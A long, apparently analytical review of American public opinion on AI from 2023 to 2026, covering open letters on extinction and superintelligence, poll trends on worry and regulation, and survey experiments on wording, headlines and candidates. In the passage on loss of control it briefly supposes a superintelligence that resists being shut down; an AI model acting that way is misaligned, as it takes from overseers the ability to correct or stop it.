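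People could also agree with the statement without worrying much about it. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15%, yet 68% said that they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life only a little bit or not at all. Someone who took those odds literally would presumably be frightened, so it is more likely that people who had never thought about the number picked one that sounded cautious.

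The statement also did not make people noticeably more worried. In April, before it came out, 72% put themselves in the same low-worry group. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. But the June poll took place only three or four days after the statement, so it could not detect a slower effect.

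### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Neither of the earlier texts had made public support a condition for AI development.

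The institute also sought signatures well beyond computer science. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, counted more than 1,000 other names on the first day. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS News that he had written to the heads of all major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. He thought they were stuck in a race that only the government could stop.

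The US government did not want to stop the development of superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had recently dismissed the idea of existential risk from AI. A week before the call for a ban was published, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Companies continued trying to build superintelligence, and no government had banned it by the end of 2025.

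The most detailed objection came from Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. As Mowshowitz recounts it, Ball thought any concrete version of the ban would be much less appealing to sign. Stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with almost unchecked power, which he considered worse than the problem. He also did not see how safety research could continue if nobody could build superintelligence until someone had proved it safe.

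The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the plan later. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not have to define "child" or "labour" before calling for a ban. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. Tegmark's example shows that a movement can start with a principle, but child labour laws could protect children only once lawmakers had set ages and working hours. Signatories did not agree on what to call the superintelligence proposal. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, just a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading would be easier to turn into law, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition".

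The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults at about the same time. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable (34%) or never be developed (30%). Those who chose "never" wanted more than the statement asked for.

Respondents heard a description of superhuman AI before giving that answer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's own report, reproduces it. Respondents heard that many researchers expected a very fast transition to superhuman AI, "potentially within months or even weeks", once AI matched human experts, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, and people needed some explanation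 of an unfamiliar idea. But the 64% measures what Americans think after a short briefing, which most voters will never have had.

Tegmark summarized the findings as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, so the 95% includes people who were unsure and about 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes.

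The same poll found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development. But people rated each approach separately and could support more than one. Two of the three most popular were treating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, and treating it like software, which usually faces much lighter rules. Some people must have supported both. The poll is good evidence that few Americans want AI companies left alone, but it is little help to a politician choosing between a strict bill and a mild one.

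### How much a signature is worth

The letters gave journalists a story with famous names in it. The Future of Life Institute listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post among the outlets that covered the 2025 statement. This list shows how widely the news spread, but not how many people read it or how long they remembered it.

The pace of signing gives a rough idea of how quickly interest in the 2025 statement faded. More than 15,000 people had signed it by the evening of the first day. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 signatures, and by August 2026 there were 134,015. The statement gained an average of about 400 signatures a day after the first day. This average overstates the pace in the later months, because so many people signed soon after the launch and because the total includes 5,000 names from a petition by another campaign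 group, Ekō.

Signatures are most informative when it matters who is signing. Before May 2023 a politician could have dismissed extinction from AI as a worry of science fiction fans. That became harder once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement warning of it. The lists of signatories still do not show what share of experts agreed, because nobody counted the people who read a letter and did not sign.

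Signature counts are weak evidence of voters' priorities. People can sign online in a minute without ranking AI above inflation, and the 2025 statement was also open to people outside the United States. If all 134,015 signatories had been American adults, they would have made up about 0.05% of the adult population, or an average of about 300 people per congressional district. That is too few to move AI off the bottom of Gallup's list, even if all of them had named it. Three hundred people who phoned their representative every week could get noticed, but the count does not show how many signatories did anything more than sign.

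## Polls on worry and regulation, 2023 to August 2026

Americans' worry about AI jumped between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. It changed much less over the next three years, although AI improved far more in that time. The longest series of comparable polls comes from Pew Research Center (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked US adults whether they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". In 2021 the question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do. The age figures in the table come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

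| More concerned than excited | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| July 31 to August 6, 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| June 22 to 28, 2026 (3,488 adults) | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Pew's December 2022 poll began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2023, many people had tried a chatbot, and the pause letter and the extinction statement had been in the news. Pew's polls cannot separate the effects of these developments. Rethink Priorities found almost no change in worry between April and June 2023, so the extinction statement was probably not the main cause.

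From 2023 to 2026, overall worry stayed between 50% and 52%, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The exact changes are uncertain because each age group is only part of the sample, but they are too large to dismiss as noise.

Pew's question can also miss deepening worry, because people who are already more concerned than excited have no stronger answer to give. Pollsters who asked other questions mostly found that worry had increased. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conducted a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Balara reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. In June 2026, 73% of 4,531 adults told Reuters/Ipsos they worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68% in 2023, according to Reuters' *Half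 of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

Two other series show larger changes. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. Some of that rise came from people who had previously given no opinion.

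The increase may have stopped in 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, and most of the respondents took part in both. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in February and March and 40% in June and July, a difference well within sampling error. Worry therefore probably deepened during 2025 without spreading to many more people.

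The Annenberg surveys are also relevant to Converse's suspicion that people invent opinions for pollsters. Annenberg compared each person's answers about AI's impact on the country, given four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and random answers would score close to 0. However, Converse compared answers over a much longer period.

Gradual-takeoff strategists expected concern to become widespread without a disaster and to keep growing in step with what AI could do. Only the first happened. People may have reacted to meeting a talking machine for the first time and then got used to each better one, as Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

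Americans also seem to be more worried than people in most other countries. Faverio and Kikuchi note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2026) that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked its question. Australians were closely divided in the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2024), with 52% saying the risks to society outweighed the benefits and 45% saying the opposite. If worry alone were enough to make a government act, the United States would be one of the likelier places for it.

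### The pace of AI

Four polls from the first half of 2026 covered whether AI was moving too fast. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters about the use of AI in the United States, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the exact percentages. Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, as reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In early May, YouGov (2026) asked adult citizens in a poll for The Economist, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" It asked a similar question in a second Economist poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

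| Poll (2026) | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23 to 26 | 1,005 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew, February 17 to 23 | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9 to 11 | 1,549 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29 to June 1 | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |

The polls in the "too fast" column differ in method, so the rise from January to early May and the fall afterward do not establish a trend in opinion. YouGov's early May poll did not let people say they were unsure, while 16% of Pew's respondents said they were. When people without an opinion are excluded, the Pew and YouGov results are close and only Fox's is very different. Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its progress, and it interviewed most of its voters by phone, so the gap between January and February is not evidence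 that opinion changed.

In all four polls, very few respondents wanted AI to move faster. Even in the Fox poll, voters who thought it was moving too fast outnumbered those who thought it was moving too slowly by about ten to one.

### Jobs, children, misinformation and electricity

People who say they worry about AI often have different things in mind. The best comparisons come from pollsters who asked the same people about several fears. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about a list of possible harms. BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, carried Reuters' report, and Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) adds a figure for loss of control. YouGov's June 2025 poll of 1,112 citizens reported how many were "very concerned", a stricter standard. Annenberg asked whether AI's impact over ten years would be positive or negative in 13 areas, covering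 some in spring 2026 and others in summer. Because the standards differ, the table is best read down each column rather than across.

| Fear | Reuters/Ipsos: concerned | YouGov: very concerned | Annenberg: expect negative impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political chaos, deepfakes or inaccurate news | 77% | 63% | 51% |
| Jobs | 71% | not reported | 58% |
| Consequences people cannot control | 67% | not reported | not asked |
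| Electricity use or household utility costs | 61% | not reported | 38% |
| Children's safety online | not reported | not reported | 61% |
| Privacy and data security | not reported | not reported | 69% |
| Human extinction | not reported | 16% | not asked |

Of the 13 areas in Annenberg's poll, respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, even though it gets less attention than jobs in arguments about AI. Children's online safety came second. Medical research was the only area with more optimists than pessimists, 57% to 16%.

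Fear of job losses has grown most clearly. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of adults who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. Quinnipiac, whose question gave no time frame, recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

People are less worried about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% the year before. Broader questions produced higher figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours, and 53% of all adults told Reuters and Ipsos that they feared for the job of someone in their household. While Quinnipiac recorded a rise, YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI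 to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

A bookkeeper who expects AI to put other bookkeepers out of work, but not her, may still blame a politician for the job losses, since voters often judge governments by how the whole country is doing. But because she doesn't expect to lose her own job, she has less reason to consider AI a more important issue than her rent.

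Polls differ on how worry about electricity compares with worry about jobs. In a Politico poll that Draeger describes, 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses, the reverse of the order in the Reuters and Annenberg results. Draeger reports these figures alongside questions about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. If respondents had just been thinking about data centers, they would naturally have had electricity in mind. In Annenberg's spring survey, 26% were unsure how AI would affect household utility bills.

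Opposition to local data centers grew faster than any other attitude Annenberg tracked. It rose from 49% in early 2026 to 61% in the summer, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Dislike of AI itself wasn't an option, so the poll doesn't show how much of the opposition is to the technology rather than to having a data center nearby.

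### Where extinction ranks

Fear of extinction from AI did not grow between 2023 and 2025. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults polled on April 3, 2023 were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November, 43% of 1,989 adults polled by YouGov were. The figure had fallen to 36% by late 2024, in a poll of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs summarized. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

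The first poll had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the pause letter just before the extinction question, which might have frightened people. A few days later, YouGov changed the order and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%. But only 43% of the same respondents were concerned about humanity ending from any cause at all, which is inconsistent with 46% fearing that AI would end it. Some people seem to start worrying about a particular danger when a question names it.

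The second April poll also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). AI also came fifth in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 citizens who could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In that poll, 16% chose robots or AI, 55% nuclear war and 22% an asteroid. When Rethink Priorities asked in April 2023 for the single most likely cause, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war.

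Results vary widely because the questions ask people to agree with claims of different strength. In May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed with the weak claim that AI could threaten humanity's future, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). Three years later, Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, though nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. In a YouGov poll in late May 2026, 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed.

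Even 22% would be tens of millions of adults. But extinction ranks near the bottom whenever polls also ask about more ordinary dangers. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about technology in general, not just AI. More than eight in ten were concerned about its effects on misinformation and on privacy, and 79% about its effects on children's development, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

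Loss of control draws much more concern than extinction, at 67% in the Reuters and Ipsos poll. The wording referred to "unpredictable consequences" that people would ultimately be unable to control. That could equally describe a superintelligence that resists being shut down or a false rumour that spreads too fast for anyone to correct, so the 67% shouldn't be counted as agreement with AI safety researchers.

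### Support for rules

Majorities wanted stricter rules throughout the period. The AI Policy Institute published some of the earliest figures. Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants AI regulated, lists these and dozens of later ones in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 40% of voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it very urgent, as Balara reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

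| Poll | What people supported or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Prefer to slow down AI development | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2024 | Government should do more to regulate AI | 77% |
| YouGov, September 2024 | Want more regulation of the AI industry | 72% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% |
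| Fox News, December 12 to 15, 2025 (1,001 voters) | Careful development, not rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% |
| Annenberg, February 17 to March 20, 2026 (1,330 adults) | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19 to 23, 2026 (1,397 adults) | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% |
| Fox News, May 15 to 18, 2026 (1,002 voters) | Extremely or very urgent for the federal government to act | 77% |
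| Annenberg, June 16 to July 19, 2026 (1,320 adults) | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% |

Only repeated questions can show a trend. The clearest rise came early, when YouGov found 72%, 15 points higher than in a similar poll a year before. Quinnipiac's figure rose by five points between 2025 and 2026, which may be a real increase. Annenberg's three-point rise could easily be chance, since the plausible range for the change runs from a two-point fall to a seven-point rise.

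Different answer options explain much of the remaining variation. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was "doing enough", while Annenberg also let people say it had done too much or about the right amount. Only about 8% chose "too much" in each of Annenberg's two surveys, so opponents of regulation would need to win over many people who are content with existing rules or want more.

Fox's December question deserves more weight than most because it gave respondents a reason to favour faster AI development. So did a Gallup survey published in September 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In that survey, 80% favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development.

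Respondents agree less about who should write the rules. In December, 28% of voters told Fox that the technology industry should oversee AI itself, 26% preferred state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. When Annenberg asked people to choose only between the federal and state governments, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% chose the states and a third were unsure.

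### Polls paid for by campaigners

Advocacy groups commissioned many of the most quoted polls, including those of the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Two other groups published polls showing that people opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws: Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and the Institute for Family Studies. Companies also pay for research. Ipsos (2026), for example, surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in the autumn of 2025.

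Sponsored polls show about as much general support for rules as independent ones. The AI Policy Institute found 77% support for more government action, close to Quinnipiac's 74%. In July 2024 the institute asked voters to choose between a careful approach and racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Fox later found 80% support for a similar approach. The institute also did not find unusually high worry. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 62% of voters in its August 2023 poll were mostly or somewhat concerned about the growth of AI, below the 68% that Reuters and Ipsos found that year.

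The gap looks wider on whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In the same August poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed it could, compared with 61% of respondents in the Reuters poll from May. But 17% of Reuters' respondents were unsure. Excluding them would raise its figure to about 73%, so the two polls may differ mainly in how they treated people with no opinion.

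Polls conflict more sharply on whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Common Sense Media's May 2025 poll found that voters trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead, respondents chose the federal government over the states by more than three to one. Both results could be accurate, because people can trust their state more and still think that a national technology needs national rules. But Common Sense Media was opposing a ban on state AI laws at the time, and only the question about trust produced a result that supported its position.

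Campaigners therefore seem to influence the picture of public opinion more through the questions they ask and how they summarize the answers than through biased samples. Public Citizen wrote that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists show that people want AI developed more slowly and under stricter rules. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, so overwhelming opposition to deployment would be surprising.

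### Differences by party, age, sex and use

In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. That May, 70% of 2020 Trump voters thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By June 2025 the parties no longer differed on Pew Research Center's question, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). By March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. The most likely explanation is that Trump had returned to office and backed the AI industry, although none of these polls tested it.

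Views on regulation divide in the same direction. Quinnipiac found that 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough, and in Annenberg's summer survey 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought it had done too little. Such majorities in both parties are rare. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so, and this 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight.

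Young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about what AI will do, but less likely to say it is moving too fast. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In YouGov's early May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families relied on. In the same poll, 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over.

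Fox's two polls gave opposite results on which age group is more cautious. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want slow development. In May 2026, 66% of the youngest voters put protecting the public before promoting innovation, compared with 88% of the oldest. Young people may mind losing to China less than older people do, or value innovation more. The age groups are also small, with total samples of about 1,000. One poll is therefore weak evidence of whether young people are more or less cautious than older people.

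Women worry about AI more than men do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it, and 61% of women and 49% of men expected it to do more harm than good in daily life. But women and men differed by only three points on whether the government was doing enough, so greater worry doesn't always come with greater support for rules.

People who use AI a lot view it more favorably. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were evenly split, with 29% expecting AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Still, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Users also worried more about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about it, compared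 with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of that gap, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to fear extinction by AI as those aged 65 and over.

### Wanting rules from a government people distrust

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In a January Fox poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence. At about the same time, 65% told Annenberg and 74% told Quinnipiac that the government should be doing more. If these polls describe the same public, at least 32% of Americans, and perhaps more than 41%, must both lack confidence in the government to regulate AI and want it to do more.

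People can want AI regulated and still doubt that the government will do it. But distrust of the government also depends on who runs it. Trump replaced Biden between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, and the share without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

The same partisanship probably affects answers about whether the government has done enough. A Democrat who thinks Trump has done too little on AI may think he has done too little on most things. The Republican figures are more informative because those respondents were criticising their own side. More than half of Republicans still wanted more regulation in every 2026 poll that included the question.

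People have little more confidence in companies. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of adults told Pew they were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Many people who want rules therefore trust neither the companies that would have to follow them nor the government that would enforce them. In the AI Policy Institute's August 2023 poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% would support a federal agency to regulate them.

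## Experiments on wording, arguments and candidates

Two polls that disagree usually differ in wording, date and sample, so it is hard to tell which caused the disagreement. Common Sense Media and Annenberg got opposite answers about whether the states or the federal government should handle AI, and either the questions or the respondents could be the reason. An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by assigning versions of a question at random. If a pollster splits 2,000 people this way, the two halves will be alike in age, party and everything else, apart from small differences due to chance. Suppose one half answers a question about slowing AI, and the other half answers the same question with an added sentence about competition with China. If 70% of the first half and 60% of the second want a slowdown, the added sentence almost certainly caused the difference. Researchers can test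 arguments and candidates' positions in the same way.

### Wording and trade-offs

Randomized tests of question wording on slowing AI are rare. In YouGov's test of April 2023, about six in ten respondents supported a six-month pause, whichever version of the question they saw. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reported lower support, at 51%, probably because 20% of its respondents were neutral. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities survey, compared with 72 to 76% across YouGov's three versions.

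None of these questions asked people to give up something else they wanted in exchange for a pause. The polling firm Change Research came closer in April 2026, when it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting the American lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, and that more Republicans favoured them than opposed them. But every respondent got the same question, so the poll can't show how many more would have chosen stricter rules if the question had not mentioned China. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether a question about slowing AI mentions China, job losses or financial costs.

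Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that included several forced choices. A ban on systems more powerful than today's got 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards and 63% when it was no regulation. Support for banning a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. The institute doesn't mention randomly splitting respondents between versions of a question, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones, but that could hardly explain a 42-point gap. Many people who support a ban in a poll may just be rejecting the only other option.

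Agree/disagree statements drew the most support in the same poll. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, such as one calling for a guaranteed off switch. In forced choices about federal oversight, the more popular side got at most 78%. The items also differ in content, so people's tendency to agree with statements explains only part of the gap.

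Some researchers try to cancel out the habit of agreeing with statements by reversing one of them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) had people rate two statements in favour of slowing AI and one against, each from 1 to 7, and reversed the last score before averaging the three. This corrects for the habit only partly, because someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5, which is still above the midpoint of 4.

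### Choosing between kinds of rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger test of trade-offs using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up options with randomly varied features. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

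Overall, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The effect was 16.8 points in the United States and was largest in the United Kingdom (22.2) and Germany (21.0). The effects in China (1.3) and India (3.0) were small enough that they could be due to chance. Americans cared much less about who wrote the rules, preferring governments to firms by only 2.8 points, and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

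The 16.8 points understate how much more often Americans chose safety proposals, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, Americans chose the safety proposal roughly 65% of the time, as calculated from the published figures. That is well below the 80% who told Fox News they preferred careful development to rapid advances. Careless answers may explain some of the difference, since 43% of the Americans failed a demanding attention check, and random choices pull the result towards 50%.

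People also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and the ratings differed little between options. A safety aim raised the rating by only 0.22 points, and even proposals with less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Similarly, people in the Future of Life Institute's poll had approved of both strict and mild rules.

The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it could matter politically, because legislators and their donors mostly resemble the first group.

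The proposals had no party labels, and labels may change the answers a lot. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, told voters that several data center policies came from "some Democrats" or "some Republicans". A Democratic proposal to make AI companies pay the full cost of their power had the support of 97% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 42% of those who voted for Trump. A Republican proposal for companies to build their own power stations voluntarily had the support of 17% of Harris voters and 93% of Trump voters. Both proposals included a promise that data centers would not raise electricity prices. Only the Democratic one was compulsory, which would explain some of the difference, but probably not the 80-point gap among Harris voters. Rules that have majority support in both parties in polls could lose one of those majorities once a party adopts them.

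### Alarming headlines and a public lecture

Critics of the pause letter said that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it distracts ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

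The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up one point. Worry about present harms did not fall consistently. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the second rise could be due to chance.

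One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

Respondents rated each kind of harm separately, so they did not have to choose which one the government should deal with first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also do not settle whether talk of existential risk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

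News of a specific abuse can raise support for stopping AI, though perhaps not by much. In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned that campaigns used AI to deceive voters supported a moratorium on AI more than people who learned about a different use of AI in campaigns. The estimated difference was 0.23, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.43, so the true effect may be close to zero. The result weakly supports gradual-takeoff strategists' expectation that visible misuse would build support for limits.

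In a Harvard study, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after an evening event on March 11, 2026, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study is much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the book with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 73% to 85%.

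Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk or none. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already about 50% before it began. The median respondent in Rethink Priorities' 2023 public poll put the chance of extinction at 15%, though the question was somewhat different. People may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers, and 40 people who answered the first survey could not be matched to anyone in the second. The newcomers changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. These groups are far too small to settle anything, but the pattern is worth testing on a random sample.

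Arguments for taking AI risk seriously can also backfire when people see counterarguments. In one series of surveys, participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after reading such an argument. The first round listed counterarguments below the argument, and participants were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. Later rounds left out the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. Voters in a contested election would usually hear both sides, as participants in the first round did.

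### Candidates and campaign messages

No published experiment seems to have measured how many votes a candidate gains or loses by taking a position on AI, compared with a position on the economy or abortion. The closest is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 people. It described a candidate for Congress to each person, randomly assigning the candidate's party (Democratic or Republican) and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants serving data centers. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

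Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties, especially among their own voters. Supporting limits on state laws hurt Republicans only in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but there it hurt them even among voters on their own side. Republicans in those states have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat.

The results are differences between the shares of respondents who said "more likely" and "less likely", not changes in vote share. A loyal Republican who says a position makes her more likely to vote Republican adds to the total without adding a vote. Toscano and Stone themselves advise treating such statements with skepticism. Respondents also knew almost nothing else about the candidate, so they did not have to weigh AI against inflation or immigration.

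Campaign researchers estimate how a message changes support by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing their voting intentions with those of people who did not see it. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports results for messages in races for governor in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026).

| Message | Change in support | Rank among tested messages |
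|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | +1.9 points | 95th percentile |
| Safeguards against AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 points | 92nd percentile |
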